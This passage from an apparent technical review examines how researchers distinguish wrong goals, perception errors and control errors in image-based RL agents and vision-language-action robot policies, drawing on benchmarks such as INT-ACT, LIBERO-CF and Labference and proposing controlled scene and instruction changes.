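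Retraining part of the network offers another test. Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, divide an agent into an encoder, which extracts features from the image, and a head, which chooses actions from those features. When an agent fails in a new environment, they keep the encoder fixed and retrain the head there. They then retrain the whole network for comparison. If V is the average reward in the new environment, with later rewards counting for less, the loss has two parts:

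recognition regret = V(whole network retrained) − V(only head retrained)

decision regret = V(only head retrained) − V(original agent)

One experiment used small mazes where the agent had to unlock a door. In training, the door's colour always matched its position, and in the test all doors were grey. An agent that received the full image had a loss of 0.911, where 1 is the largest possible loss. Decision regret made up 0.647 of this, though the split varied widely between runs. Another agent received images with false doors in the same colour, so that it could learn only from the colour. Its loss was 0.837, of which 0.607 was recognition regret. The two agents did almost equally badly in the grey mazes, but retraining the head recovered much less of the loss for the agent that had relied on colour.

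If the green-channel agent's encoder had discarded the red line, a retrained head could not learn to find it, and "perceptual shortcut" would be the better description. If a retrained head could learn to find the line, the encoder had kept the information and the original head had not used it. That result still wouldn't show that the agent had the wrong goal. The full-image agent's encoder, for example, represented grey doors very differently from coloured ones, and its head had never learned how to respond to those unfamiliar features. Hüyük and colleagues count this as decision regret, although the agent could have had the right goal.

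Later maze experiments found the opposite preference, with shape influencing the agents' choices more than colour did. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach objects of various colours and shapes, using images in which each maze square was 16 by 16 pixels. They then tested every pair of 24 objects in 100 attempts per pair, separately recording the attempts in which an agent reached neither. Brown and Young attribute the preference for shape to a known tendency of such networks to classify images by shape. Their mazes and network also differed from those in the earlier studies, so the reversal can't be attributed to the larger squares alone.

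The agents' choices were consistent enough that giving each object a single score predicted the favoured object in about 90% of pairs left out of the fitting. Consistency might look like evidence of a goal, but Brown and Young's own model shows how perception could produce it. For an agent that starts with no preferences and trains on goal g, the model makes the value of another object x proportional to

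x · SSᵀg,

where x and g list the objects' colours and shapes. S is a fitted matrix that represents how readily the network learns each feature and how much it confuses one feature with another. The expression measures how similar the two objects are to the network. An object could score highly because the agent values its features, or because the network barely distinguishes it from the goal. Black, for example, had the weakest influence of all the features, and the maze walls were also black. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, so the pattern across their many agents is more reliable than the ranking for any one of them.

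### An agent with a known blind spot

In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues deliberately created a perception error. They found a pattern of activity in a CoinRun network that corresponded to buzzsaws, a stationary hazard, and edited the weights so that later layers no longer received it. Over 10,000 levels, the share that the agent failed by hitting a buzzsaw rose from 0.37% to 12.76%. Other failures did not measurably increase.

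Someone who watched only the videos might think the agent had become worse at jumping or had stopped avoiding buzzsaws for some other reason. The agent performed as well as before with other hazards, which is evidence against a general loss of skill but not against indifference to buzzsaws. The researchers knew the cause because they had removed the information themselves.

The edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. When the researchers made buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it hit them in 32.20% of levels, more often than the edited agent did, so the edited network must have had other ways to detect them. An agent that avoids an object most of the time may therefore still have a perceptual fault.

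The original agent made perception errors too. In one level, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw, and the agent, which had no memory, moved into the buzzsaw's path. In another, the network mistook a yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. Its estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98% for one step, but the agent's behaviour did not change. A perception error can therefore occur during an attempt without causing the agent's behaviour.

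### What carries over to robot arms

The methods from these experiments apply to robots better than the findings about colour do. Before concluding that a robot ignored the red mug, an engineer can check that the mug is still distinguishable in the image the policy receives, after any cropping or shrinking. A robot's own arm can also hide a mug from the camera, much as the enemy hid the buzzsaw. Most vision-language-action models have no memory of earlier images, so they can't rely on an earlier view of the mug.

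A robot study also needs a baseline for accidental contact, especially if any movement of the distractor counts as a wrong choice. In simulation, an experimenter can erase the distractor from the camera images but leave its body on the table. On a real table, they can remove the distractor and record how often the gripper passes through the space where it stood. Both baselines may overestimate accidental contact, because a robot that detects the distractor may steer around it.

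Repeating the training with many seeds is much harder. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained each of their simplified agents in about 40 minutes of GPU time, but they consider such experiments infeasible for the largest AI models. They warn that an explanation may hold for one trained network but fail for another that differs only in its seed. A diagnosis of one robot policy has the same limitation unless someone retrains the policy with other seeds.

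The colour-channel result may not apply to robots. Real objects are rarely pure red or green, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek point out, and a vision-language-action model has learned from a vast range of images before it controls an arm. The maze agents also learned a single fixed goal, so they could not misread a request or attach "red" to the wrong object, and they had no gripper to miss with. Choosing the wrong object therefore has more possible causes in a robot than in a maze agent, but with a robot the experimenter can also change the request without changing the scene.

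## Scored robot trials: which object it went for and whether it succeeded

Researchers usually judge a robot policy by running it many times and counting successes. If the task is to lift the red mug, a success rate counts lifting the blue mug and dropping the red one as the same failure. Some studies therefore also score which object the arm approached or grasped. These scores, together with how the arm moved, can often distinguish a control error from an error in choosing or perceiving the target, but they are much less useful for distinguishing a wrong goal from a misperception.

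### What the movement looks like

As in the two-mug calculation, a direct reach that ends in a clean grasp of a distractor makes a control error unlikely but does not rule out the other explanations. A smooth reach without a grasp is weaker evidence. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders, 2026) describes simulated arms that made smooth, confident grasping motions towards seemingly arbitrary places and occasionally picked up an object by chance. Such an arm may not be going for any object. When the table held only one object, the arms moved less smoothly but came close to the requested object more often.

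If the hand always stops three centimetres to the left of the correct object, the network has probably selected the correct target. The error is more likely to be in the estimated position or the arm's calibration. Moving the camera slightly may help show which, because an error in reading positions from the image should change with the viewpoint, while a miscalibrated joint should produce the same offset. The test is less useful for a policy trained from only one viewpoint, which may fail altogether when the camera moves.

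Sometimes the hand comes down in the gap between two objects. *INTACT* (2026) describes a robot controller that predicts an average movement, and notes that averaging can blend incompatible ways of acting. If half the demonstrations went to the left mug and half to the right one, the average movement goes to neither. The network has not selected a target in that case, so "wrong goal" would be a misleading label. Policies such as π0 can avoid this by sampling one movement from a range of learned possibilities. In those policies, a reach into the gap more likely comes from a position error or from a change of target between short sequences of movements.

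If a policy has no memory, its repeated attempts to grasp the same wrong object are not independent evidence that it is pursuing that object, because it computes each attempt from a nearly identical image. A retry is more informative if the failed grasp knocks the object aside. If the hand then follows the object to its new place, the policy is tracking the object rather than replaying a memorised motion.

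Slips after a correct approach are the clearest sign of a control error. *Labference* (2026), a benchmark for laboratory robots, includes pictures of a gripper holding a 20-gram weight upright in a successful attempt and tilted in a failed one. The robot had chosen the right weight both times. Perception may still contribute to the failure, since the robot may grip an object at a bad angle if its network estimates the object's orientation incorrectly.

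### Scoring the choice separately

A benchmark can count how often the robot grasps any candidate object and how often it grasps the right one. In *RoboSemanticBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave simulated robots multiple-choice questions and had them pick up the block that stood for the correct answer. The blocks' positions and assigned answers changed between attempts. They trained nine policies on demonstrations and ran 500 attempts on each of six sets of questions. On average, π0.5 grasped some block in 99.7% of attempts but succeeded with the right one in 21.8%.

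To measure the choice apart from the grasping, Yu and colleagues calculate

score = (T/G − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N),

where T is the success rate with the right block, G is the rate of grasping any block, and N is the number of blocks. Random choice gives 0 and perfect choice gives 1. On arithmetic questions with four blocks, π0.5 had a G of 98.0% and a T of 32.8%. Its score was therefore (0.335 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.11. The overall pattern barely changed when everyday objects such as toy cars and shoes replaced the blocks.

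Inability to grasp the blocks can't explain these results, but the network may have failed to work out the answer, matched the right answer to the wrong block, or ignored the question. A policy can also score near 0 without choosing at random. One that always took the leftmost of four blocks would be right about a quarter of the time, because the correct block is equally likely to be in any position. To detect such a habit, researchers have to record which block the policy took and where that block was, as well as whether the choice was correct.

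A robot may pick up the wrong object, put it down and then complete the task. *OA-WAM* (2026) sorts attempts by the first object the robot grasps, so such an attempt still counts as a wrong first grasp. A grasp counts only if both fingers hold the object at least one centimetre above its starting height for three consecutive simulation steps, which excludes most accidental bumps. The paper's policy made 134 wrong first grasps, against 190 for a comparison policy. The number of attempts with no grasp was similar, at 80 and 76 respectively. The improvement therefore came from choosing the right object more often, not from gripping better.

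### Close to the right object, but no success

Two studies that scored object choice separately from task success reached opposite conclusions about where robot policies fail. *From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that policies usually went to the right object but often failed to complete the task. The study's benchmark, INT-ACT, has 50 simulated tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate. Each policy ran 72 times per task, using 24 starting layouts and three random seeds.

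An attempt counts as a correct intention if the gripper comes within five centimetres of the right object in any frame. It counts as a correct grasp if the gripper holds that object at any point, and as a success if the robot completes the task. The table gives the results for a version of π0 that the researchers fine-tuned on a large set of robot demonstrations.

| INT-ACT tasks | Correct intention | Correct grasp | Success |
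|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all categories | 84.5% | 54.4% | 30.4% |
| Original simple tasks | 99.0% | 77.8% | 47.6% |
| Distractors added | 82.9% | 61.1% | 25.2% |
| Object described through common knowledge | 89.5% | 45.4% | 26.4% |
| Common-knowledge description and distractors | 38.9% | 17.2% | 10.6% |

Fang and colleagues call the difference between the first and last columns an "intention-action gap". They conclude that the policies can broadly identify what to do but have difficulty doing it.

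The intention score measures where the gripper went. A policy has to select the carrot and locate it to approach it deliberately, so a low score could come from a wrong goal or a perception error. A high score can also mislead, because the gripper may pass within five centimetres of the carrot on its way to something else.

The choice was also very easy in the original tasks, because the scenes contained only the object to move and the place to put it. A policy that ignored the object's name and went for whichever object was loose could have scored 100%. The 99.0% in the table is good evidence that π0 could find the object, but not that it used the name to choose it.

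The drop from intention to grasp is better evidence of control errors, since the gripper was near the right object but did not pick it up. Fang and colleagues also found that changing only the destination could change the rate of grasping the same object by up to 40%, even though the required grasp was the same, for example, whether a carrot would go on a plate or a keyboard. An engineer therefore can't assume that a policy that grasps an object well in one scene will still do so when something else on the table changes.

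### Behind the 38.9% average

The lowest intention score in the table combines five tasks with scores ranging from 6.9% to 81.9%. In one task, the instruction asked for a rabbit's favourite vegetable while a toy rabbit sat near the carrot. π0 approached the carrot in 33.3% of attempts and moved a wrong object in 51.4%. With the same instruction but no toy rabbit, it approached the carrot in 87.5% of attempts and moved a wrong object in 2.8%.

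π0 failed differently on the spoon task. When the instruction described the spoon indirectly, π0 approached it in 51.4% of attempts, whether or not distractors were present. With distractors, it moved a wrong object in only 4.2% of attempts, so in at least 44% of those attempts the gripper neither came near the spoon nor moved a wrong object. The unfamiliar wording seems to have disrupted the behaviour without redirecting it to another object, so the low intention score here is not evidence of a wrong goal.

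When π0 was told to put orange juice on a plate, adding an orange to the scene cut its intention score from 87.5% to 1.4%. With the orange present, it moved a wrong object in 77.8% of attempts. A binding failure is a natural explanation, because the word "orange" fits the fruit as well as the carton, but a preference for fruit over cartons would produce the same scores. Asking for a carton of milk beside the same orange would help separate the two explanations, because the word "milk" doesn't fit the fruit.

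Fang and colleagues also showed the rabbit scene to PaliGemma, the vision-language model on which π0 is built, before any robot training. It could work out which object the instruction meant. This makes it less likely that the puzzle was too hard for a model of this kind. The result does not show whether π0 lost this ability during robot training or kept it but did not use it to choose a target.

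### A grasp, but of the wrong object

Emukpere and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that policies keep their grasping skill but lose the ability to select the requested object. They put an apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug and a marker on a simulated table and asked the robot to grasp one of them. They varied how far each object could be from its usual position and trained separate policies for each amount of variation. Most of their tests used SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model with 450 million parameters.

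Each condition had 100 scored attempts. "Success" means the robot is holding the requested object at the end. "Grasp-anything" means it grasped at least one object at any time, and "reach" means the hand finished within five centimetres of the requested object.

In a further test, they trained SmolVLA with each object in only three of five regions. They then tested it on the object-region pairings it had seen and on the held-out ones, in which the object and the region had each appeared in training but never together.

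| Placement of objects | Success | Grasp-anything | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 4 × 6 cm regions | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| Within 8 × 12 cm regions | 37 | 48 | 93 |
| Within 12 × 16 cm regions | 41 | 50 | 100 |
| Anywhere in a 35 × 50 cm area | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| Familiar object-region pairings | 44 | 57 | 100 |
| Held-out object-region pairings | 0 | 31 | 2 |

The perfect reach score in the smallest regions does not show that the policy used its cameras to find the object. No point in a 4 × 6 cm rectangle is more than 3.6 cm from the centre, so a policy that had memorised the centre as the destination for each object's name would finish within five centimetres of the object every time.

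The 12 × 16 cm regions are a better test because, if objects are equally likely to be anywhere in a region, only about 41% of positions lie within five centimetres of its centre. SmolVLA reached the requested object in all 100 attempts, so it must have adjusted to the object's position. It could still have used the name only to choose a region and then gone to whatever object was there.

In those larger regions, most failures look like control errors. The hand finished near the requested object every time, but in half the attempts the robot grasped nothing. Emukpere and colleagues say that execution limits performance in these layouts. The larger π0.5 had the same difficulty. It finished near the requested object in 60 of 100 attempts but grasped an object in only 11. The evidence for failures to select the right object comes from the fully random and held-out conditions.

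### What chance would produce

With full randomisation, SmolVLA grasped something in 12 attempts and succeeded in two. If it had grasped one of the five objects at random each time and always held on, the expected number of successes would be 2.4, and the probability of two or fewer would be 0.56. The result fits random choice well, but twelve grasps are too few to rule out some ability to select the requested object. A policy that picked the requested object 40% of the time, twice the chance rate, would still produce two or fewer successes with probability 0.08.

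Twelve grasps in 100 attempts are also weak evidence that the policy kept its grasping skill. When the requested object was alone on the table, still in a random place, SmolVLA grasped it in 24 attempts and finished near it in 38, so it usually failed even without other objects to choose from. With two objects, it grasped something in four attempts, fewer than with five. Emukpere and colleagues suspect that an arm making the same sweep regardless of the scene is more likely to catch an object by accident when the table is crowded. If so, the grasp-anything score depends partly on the number of objects on the table.

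Success rose from two attempts with five objects to 15 with one, which they take as evidence that object selection causes the failures in crowded scenes. Removing the need to choose did help, but only 15 in 100 attempts succeeded even then, so poor localisation or poor grasping must account for many of the failures too. More data did not solve either problem for SmolVLA. With 100,000 demonstrations instead of 10,000, it grasped something in 10 attempts and succeeded in one.

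The held-out pairings give stronger evidence about selection. The robot grasped something in 31 attempts and never succeeded. If each grasp had a one-in-five chance of landing on the requested object, the probability of no successes would be 0.8³¹, or about 0.001, so random choice is a poor explanation.

This calculation is rough because a robot that picks up the right object but drops it before the end counts under grasp-anything but not under success. In the test with one object, every grasp was of the right object, but only 15 of the 24 attempts with a grasp succeeded. If correct grasps lasted as often with the held-out pairings, the chance of success after a random grasp would be 0.2 × 15/24, or 0.125. The probability of no successes in 31 would then be 0.875³¹, or about 0.016, which is less extreme but still low.

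The reach score supports the same conclusion. SmolVLA's hand finished near the requested object in two of the 100 attempts, while going to one of the five regions at random should have put it there in about 20. The policy probably chose by location, having learned that the mug belongs in certain regions, and found another object there. But a hand that often stopped in empty space would also have a low reach score, and the published scores do not include which object the robot grasped or which region it visited.

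Even if the policy chose by location, the cause would still be uncertain. It may have been heading for a particular place or replaying a memorised movement, and a different starting pose could help to tell these apart. It may also have used position to identify objects, treating whatever stood at the back left as the mug. That would be a perception error, and other evidence would be needed to distinguish it from having learned to go to that place.

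### Why the two conclusions differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the tasks. The simplest INT-ACT scenes had only one object to pick up, so almost any competent approach counted as a correct intention. Emukpere and colleagues always had five graspable objects in their main tests, so a policy had to use the instruction to choose among them. Their hardest conditions also removed the link between an object's name and its usual place, which INT-ACT did not set out to do.

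The scoring widened the difference, because Fang and colleagues gave credit for approaching the right object at any frame, while Emukpere and colleagues gave credit for being near it at the end. A gripper that brushed past the right mug and lifted another would count as having the correct intention under Fang and colleagues' INT-ACT rule but could fail Emukpere and colleagues' reach test. Under grasp-anything, a robot got credit for skill even when it caught an object by accident.

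Each study also contains results that resemble the other's. When the requested object stayed within its usual region, SmolVLA reached it but often failed to grip it, much as π0 did in INT-ACT. When an orange stood beside the orange juice, π0 went to the wrong object, as SmolVLA seems to have done with the held-out pairings. Whether selection or execution looks worse depends heavily on how many plausible targets the scene contains and how closely the layout matches the training data, so neither study's main result describes a fixed weakness of robot policies in general. Because the studies used different policies and training data, comparing them can't show how much each factor contributed.

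### The right object, held by the wrong part

A policy can also select the right object but grasp the wrong part. Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, tested five policies in simulation with requests such as "pick up the hot pan". To succeed, the robot had to lift the pan by its handle. The best policy succeeded in 26.6% of attempts. When the researchers dropped the requirement to grasp a particular part, success rates roughly doubled.

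Guru and colleagues conclude that the policies can often grasp but fail to reason about where to grasp. In the failed attempts where the policy still lifted the pan, inability to lift it was not the cause. But adding any requirement to a success condition can only lower the success rate, and a handle may be harder to grip than a rim. Showing that the policies chose badly would require knowing how often they could grasp the handle when it was the only option.

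Changing the wording of the instruction gives better evidence. Success rates changed little when the robot was explicitly told to hold the pan by the handle, or when it was just asked to pick up the pan. If the policies had understood the explicit request but lacked the skill to carry it out, they might have made more failed attempts at the handle. The small effect suggests that the instruction had little influence on which part they grasped, but success rates alone do not show where the failed attempts were aimed.

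The same benchmark has a task in which other objects crowd around the target. The researchers labelled 611 attempts by hand.

| Outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Contact with no graspable object | 177 |
| Failed grasp of the right object | 159 |
| Wrong object | 157 |
| Success | 92 |
| Right object attempted, but collision with clutter | 26 |

In more crowded scenes, the "wrong object" category accounted for nearly all of the fall in success. Guru and colleagues interpret this as a sign that perception is a weak point. But their definition requires only that the gripper touch an object other than the target, and accidental contact becomes more likely as more objects surround the target. To distinguish a wrong choice from a collision, the annotator must judge which object the arm was reaching for, which is what the label is supposed to tell us. Even if the arm was reaching for the wrong object,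 a learned preference could explain that as well as a perception error could.

The five policies learned from robot demonstrations which object to choose. A modular planning system that did not learn this way succeeded nearly twice as often as the best of them, but its success rate also fell as clutter increased. Clutter therefore probably makes the target harder to see or reach, which would explain some of the difficulty without a learned habit.

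Having another AI model label the attempts would not have solved the problem. Guru and colleagues gave several vision-language models still frames from the attempts and asked them to pick one of the five outcomes. Gemini 3.1 chose "wrong object" 257 times, but the human label matched in only 126 of those cases. In simulation, a program can instead read contacts and object positions directly, which reliably shows what the gripper touched but not why.

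### Choosing a weight and moving it

The weighing task in *Labference* makes it easier to separate the robot's choice from its movement. A balance holds a sample of unknown mass, and the robot must reach a target reading by adding one of four standard weights (10, 20, 50 or 100 grams). If the balance reads 130 grams and the target is 180, the robot should add the 50-gram weight. The benchmark's rules require recording the first identifiable choice and keeping that record even if the robot later corrects itself, but the first published results give only totals for each policy.

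A system in which a GPT model directed the robot chose the right weight in all 10 trials and completed the task in 8. In the two failures, the weight reportedly slipped or fell and the robot tried to grasp it again. Classifying these as control errors is well supported, because the robot had already identified the weight it needed. Ten trials are too few for a precise estimate, but a robot guessing among four weights would almost never choose correctly ten times in a row.

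The researchers also trained π0.5 and GR00T N1.5 on 180 demonstrations each and tested them in 50 attempts. π0.5 chose the right weight in 10 attempts and completed 8, while GR00T N1.5 chose correctly in 9 and completed 4. When π0.5 chose the right weight, it finished the task as often as the GPT-driven system did. The conditions differed and the numbers are small, but the large difference in overall success seems to have come mainly from the choice of weight.

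In one failed attempt, the balance read 170 grams, the target was 180, and π0.5 moved the 100-gram weight onto the balance. Poor gripping can't explain that result, but π0.5 may have misread the display or the label on the weight, subtracted wrongly, or not used the numbers at all.

The policies chose the correct weight in 20% and 18% of attempts, close to what guessing among four weights would achieve. Yet the researchers noticed that the policies repeatedly chose the same weight even when the required mass changed, which looks more like a preference than guessing. They have not yet established whether the preference is for a particular weight or for a position on the table. Because they rearranged the weights between attempts, a record of which weight was chosen each time and where it stood could show whether weight or position explains the choices.

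## Controlled changes to the instruction or the scene

After a robot takes the wrong mug, an experimenter can change one thing, such as the colour word in the request, and keep the mugs, lighting, camera and the arm's starting pose the same. If the robot then reliably does something else, the change caused the difference. If it doesn't, any explanation that predicted a difference loses support.

Small differences in placement can determine whether a grasp succeeds, so each changed attempt needs to be paired with an unchanged one that has the same starting positions. The change also has to reach the policy. Chen and colleagues describe a fault in the released code of *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a benchmark that alters familiar simulated tasks. When a test called for a new instruction, the code scored the new task but gave the policy the old instruction, so even a robot that followed its instructions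 perfectly would have appeared to ignore the request. Chen and colleagues corrected the fault, then checked the tasks with a scripted program that read the delivered instruction and had every object's exact position. In tests that requested a different object, the program succeeded in 90 of 100 attempts, which showed that the tasks were feasible, while π0.5 succeeded in 11.0%.

### Six tests and their predictions

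Suppose the blue mug stands just to the right of the red one, and the robot lifts the blue mug when someone asks for the red. The table compares four specific explanations:

- **Wrong goal:** the policy has a habit of lifting the blue mug, whatever the request.
- **Misperception:** the policy registers red as blue and blue as red.
- **Control error:** the arm heads for the red mug, but the hand drifts to the right.
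- **Replayed motion:** the arm repeats a memorised movement that ends where the blue mug stands.

| Change | Wrong goal | Misperception | Control error | Replayed motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request the blue mug | Lifts blue | Lifts red | Misses blue on the right | Lifts blue |
| Remove the blue mug | Lifts red or stalls | Lifts red or stalls | Closes on air beside red | Closes on air at the old spot |
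| Show only the red mug, in a new place | Lifts red or stalls | Lifts red or stalls | Closes on air beside red | Closes on air at the old spot |
| Exchange the two mugs | Lifts blue in its new place | Lifts blue in its new place | Misses red on the right | Lifts red |
| Paint the blue mug green | Lifts it only if the habit is not tied to blue | Unclear, since neither mug now looks red | Lifts green | Lifts green |
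| Slide the blue mug away during the reach | Follows blue | Follows blue | Closes on air | Closes on air |

Only the request for the blue mug clearly distinguishes the wrong goal from the swapped colours, assuming, as discussed earlier, that the request does not affect colour perception. If the network instead identified the colours correctly but located the red mug too far to the right, the misperception column would look much like the control column.

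Swapping the mugs can produce a misleading success. A robot that replays its earlier motion now reaches the red mug, as the person asked, without having used the request.

Sliding the mug during the reach tests whether the arm keeps tracking it. The arm may respond late, because many policies finish a chunk of actions before they process another image. At 20 actions per second, a chunk of eight takes 0.4 seconds, so an arm that doesn't respond for that long may still be tracking the mug.

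### New requests in familiar scenes

The most systematic version of the request test is LIBERO-CF, a benchmark from *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind INT-ACT). It is built from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks. Policies fine-tuned on LIBERO have usually learned only one or a few tasks in each scene. LIBERO-CF keeps the familiar layouts but gives "counterfactual" instructions, which ask for a different task that the robot could do there.

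It has 50 tasks in four groups. Fifteen have target objects that were only background in training, ten have a different target object, ten involve several steps with new targets, and fifteen use objects absent from the fine-tuning data. Each policy attempts every task 50 times. The "grounding rate" is the share of attempts in which the gripper touches the requested object, whether or not the robot completes the task. The researchers also score contact with the object from the original training task and completion of that original task.

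| Policy | Touched requested object | Touched familiar object | Completed requested task | Completed familiar task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

With their original instructions, the policies succeeded in 94% to 97% of attempts, and they usually went to the familiar object even when asked for a different one. Random movement errors can't explain why they completed the familiar task so often. Consistently mistaking each object for the other can't explain it either, because the policies would then have gone to the wrong object under the original instructions too. They could still be following a habit, replaying a motion or failing to link the new words to the right object.

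Contact is only a rough measure of choice. On the tasks with background objects, π0 touched the requested object in 70.9% of attempts and the familiar one in 37.1%. These add up to 108%, so the gripper touched both objects in at least 8% of attempts.

Trials on a real arm narrow the explanations further. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one task in each scene and one demonstration of each alternative task. In one scene, three identical white cups stood at the left, middle and right. When the instruction named a rarely demonstrated position, the robot touched the correct cup in two of ten trials for one position and three of ten for the other. The cups looked the same and required the same grip, so the robot can't have confused them by appearance or needed a different grip for each. It could still have misinterpreted "left" and "right".

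*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) describes a smaller test with a fruit-picking policy. When the researchers replaced "pear" in the instruction with the name of another fruit on the table, the robot still reached for the pear in all ten attempts. When they instead moved the requested fruit, the robot grasped it in only 3 of 18 attempts and went to the old location in the others. The robot therefore did not treat the pear as a goal to pursue wherever it was placed.

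### Taking away the instruction

Fang and colleagues also ran the three policies on the original LIBERO tasks with the camera images but no instruction. On the Object tasks, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 98.2% of attempts, compared with 98.4% with the instruction. π0.5 fell from 98.2% to 56.6%, and π0 from 98.8% to 26.8%. The researchers conclude that all the policies keep high performance from vision alone, but this is much truer of OpenVLA-OFT than of π0.

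The ten Goal tasks take place in the same scene and differ only in their instructions. Without the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 10.0% of attempts and π0.5 in 10.2%, about what a robot would score by always doing the same one of the ten tasks. OpenVLA-OFT can therefore use an instruction when training has made it necessary, and its near-perfect score on the Object tasks shows that it could do those tasks from the scene alone.

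When the policies received the instruction but no images, success fell to nearly zero. The researchers take this as evidence that language plays a secondary role. But the result is weak evidence of how much the policies use language, because a robot that understood every word would also fail if it couldn't find the objects.

Researchers recorded where π0.5 closed its gripper over 50 trials on pick-and-place tasks. With the familiar instruction, the grasps clustered tightly around the familiar object. With a new instruction, they spread over both the requested object and the familiar one. With no instruction, most were again around the familiar object. The new instruction therefore shifted some grasps towards the requested object but did not reliably override the influence of the scene.

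### Following the scene or following the words

An arm that returns to a familiar place may be responding to the scene or to the words, because each predicted the other in training. Zhang and colleagues used two changes to separate these explanations. First, they swapped the requested object with another one, as described earlier, and most policies went to the requested object's old position, which is consistent with both explanations. They then left the scene alone and requested a different object, one that had stood somewhere else in its own training task. A policy that follows the scene should go where it usually acts in that scene. One that has tied the words to a place should go where the newly requested object stood in training, and one that finds the named object should go to that object's current position.

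OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA followed the scene and barely responded to the new request. π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 went to where the newly requested object had been in training, even though the object was now elsewhere. A study that only counted failures would have missed this difference. The π policies' response confirms that the changed instructions reached them.

π0.5 was a partial exception. After the original swap, it closed its gripper on the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts. An inability to find the object in its new position therefore can't fully explain the other 158 failures. Zhang and colleagues warn, however, that in two of the five tasks the moved object had landed in a place that was familiar from another task. When they excluded grasps that this coincidence might explain, 29 of the 42 remained.

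### Removing the familiar object

Fang and colleagues next removed the familiar object from the 15 scenes in which the instruction asked for a background object, and kept the instructions the same. The last column of the table is the success rate divided by the contact rate, which estimates how often the robot finished the task once it had touched the right object.

| Policy | Touched requested object, before → after removal | Success, before → after | Success per contact, before → after |
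|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.8% → 31.9% | 1.1% → 14.4% | 16% → 45% |
| π0 | 70.9% → 92.7% | 34.4% → 51.1% | 49% → 55% |
| π0.5 | 39.3% → 68.5% | 24.4% → 54.4% | 62% → 79% |
| Average | 39.0% → 64.4% | 20.0% → 40.0% | 51% → 62% |

The recovery shows that the policies could often find and grasp the requested object in that position. A problem in selecting the target therefore explains many of the original failures better than a lack of skill does. The researchers go further and call the familiar objects "strong visual attractors".

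However, removing the familiar object also leaves fewer things to collide with, may uncover part of the target, and takes away an object that the network might mistake for the target. If removal had affected only which object the policy chose, the success rate per contact should have stayed about the same, but it rose for all three policies. For π0.5, more frequent contact would by itself have raised success from 24.4% to about 42.5%. The remaining rise, to 54.4%, came from finishing the task more often after contact. Less clutter could explain this, as could accidental contact in the original scenes, where an arm on its way to the familiar object may have brushed the requested one.

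Even with the familiar object removed, OpenVLA-OFT failed to touch the requested one in 68.1% of attempts. The results don't explain why, but it may have gone to the empty place where the familiar object used to be. In *LIBERO-PRO*, researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing and asked the robot for it. The robot reached for the bottle's usual spot and closed its gripper on nothing. The paper reports nearly the same movement when the instruction was random letters. If that run used the faulty code, though, the policy may have received the original instruction instead.

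### The missing control

To find out how much of the improvement comes from reduced clutter, the researchers could have removed an irrelevant object instead, one about as large as the familiar object and as close to the target, but which the policy had never learned to pick up in that scene. If removing it helped just as much, the policy would not be especially drawn to the familiar object. If removing it made no difference, the case for a selection problem would be much stronger. The researchers could also have replaced the familiar object with an unfamiliar one of the same size, which would keep the amount of clutter constant.

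Other studies have tested the effects of clutter, but not always with irrelevant objects. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) placed one, four or seven distractors around a target. As the number grew, the success rates of earlier VLAs fell below 10%. But the distractors came from eight objects used in training, so each one could also trigger a habit learned there. *Distracted Robot* (2025) has a more suitable design. It adds random household objects that do not make the request ambiguous, keeps them away from the target, and scores scenes separately according to whether the objects hide part of the target.

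The type of distractor can also help identify the cause. *Towards Fine-Grained Object Manipulation* (2026) compared several policies with the target alone, with other objects present, and with look-alikes present. With the target alone, all of them succeeded in 66% to 93% of attempts. S²-Diffusion, one of the policies, stayed robust with ordinary distractors, but with look-alikes its success rate and those of two other policies fell to between 13% and 50%. Crowding is therefore an unlikely cause of S²-Diffusion's failures, and confusion between similar objects is a better explanation. The other two policies had already declined with ordinary distractors, so their failures among look-alikes could have both causes.

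*Veo-Act* (2026) extends this idea by testing three kinds of distractor in matched scenes with and without each one. One looks like the target, one looks different but lies on the way to it, and one is visible to the wrist camera while the target is not. A large improvement after removing only the look-alike would suggest that the robot had confused it with the target. An improvement after removing the object on the route would suggest that the object had blocked or diverted the arm.

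An experimenter can also change what the policy sees without changing what the arm can hit. *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation* (2026) presents a program that paints distractors out of the camera image while leaving the target and the robot visible. If the familiar object were painted out but left on the table, any improvement would have to come from the changed image. Painting out an irrelevant object would again be the right comparison.

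### Bringing the arm to the right object

Moving the arm to the requested object, with the distractor still on the table, avoids much of the problem with clutter. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Where, Preserving How*, divide success at each stage of a task into two probabilities:

P(success) = P(reaching the right object) × P(success after reaching it).

They call the first factor binding and the second competence. "Binding" here covers every reason for not reaching the right object, including a wrong goal, a misperception, and a failure to connect the word to the object.

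One experiment measured the second factor by testing π0.5 on eight tasks that recombined familiar objects, destinations and scenes. A separate controller moved the hand above the requested object, to a position that matched the demonstrations, and the unchanged policy then took over without further help. Over 50 paired trials per task, this raised the rate of successful grasps from 64.5% to 95.8%. Evidently, the policy could still grasp these objects but had often failed to bring the hand to a suitable starting position.

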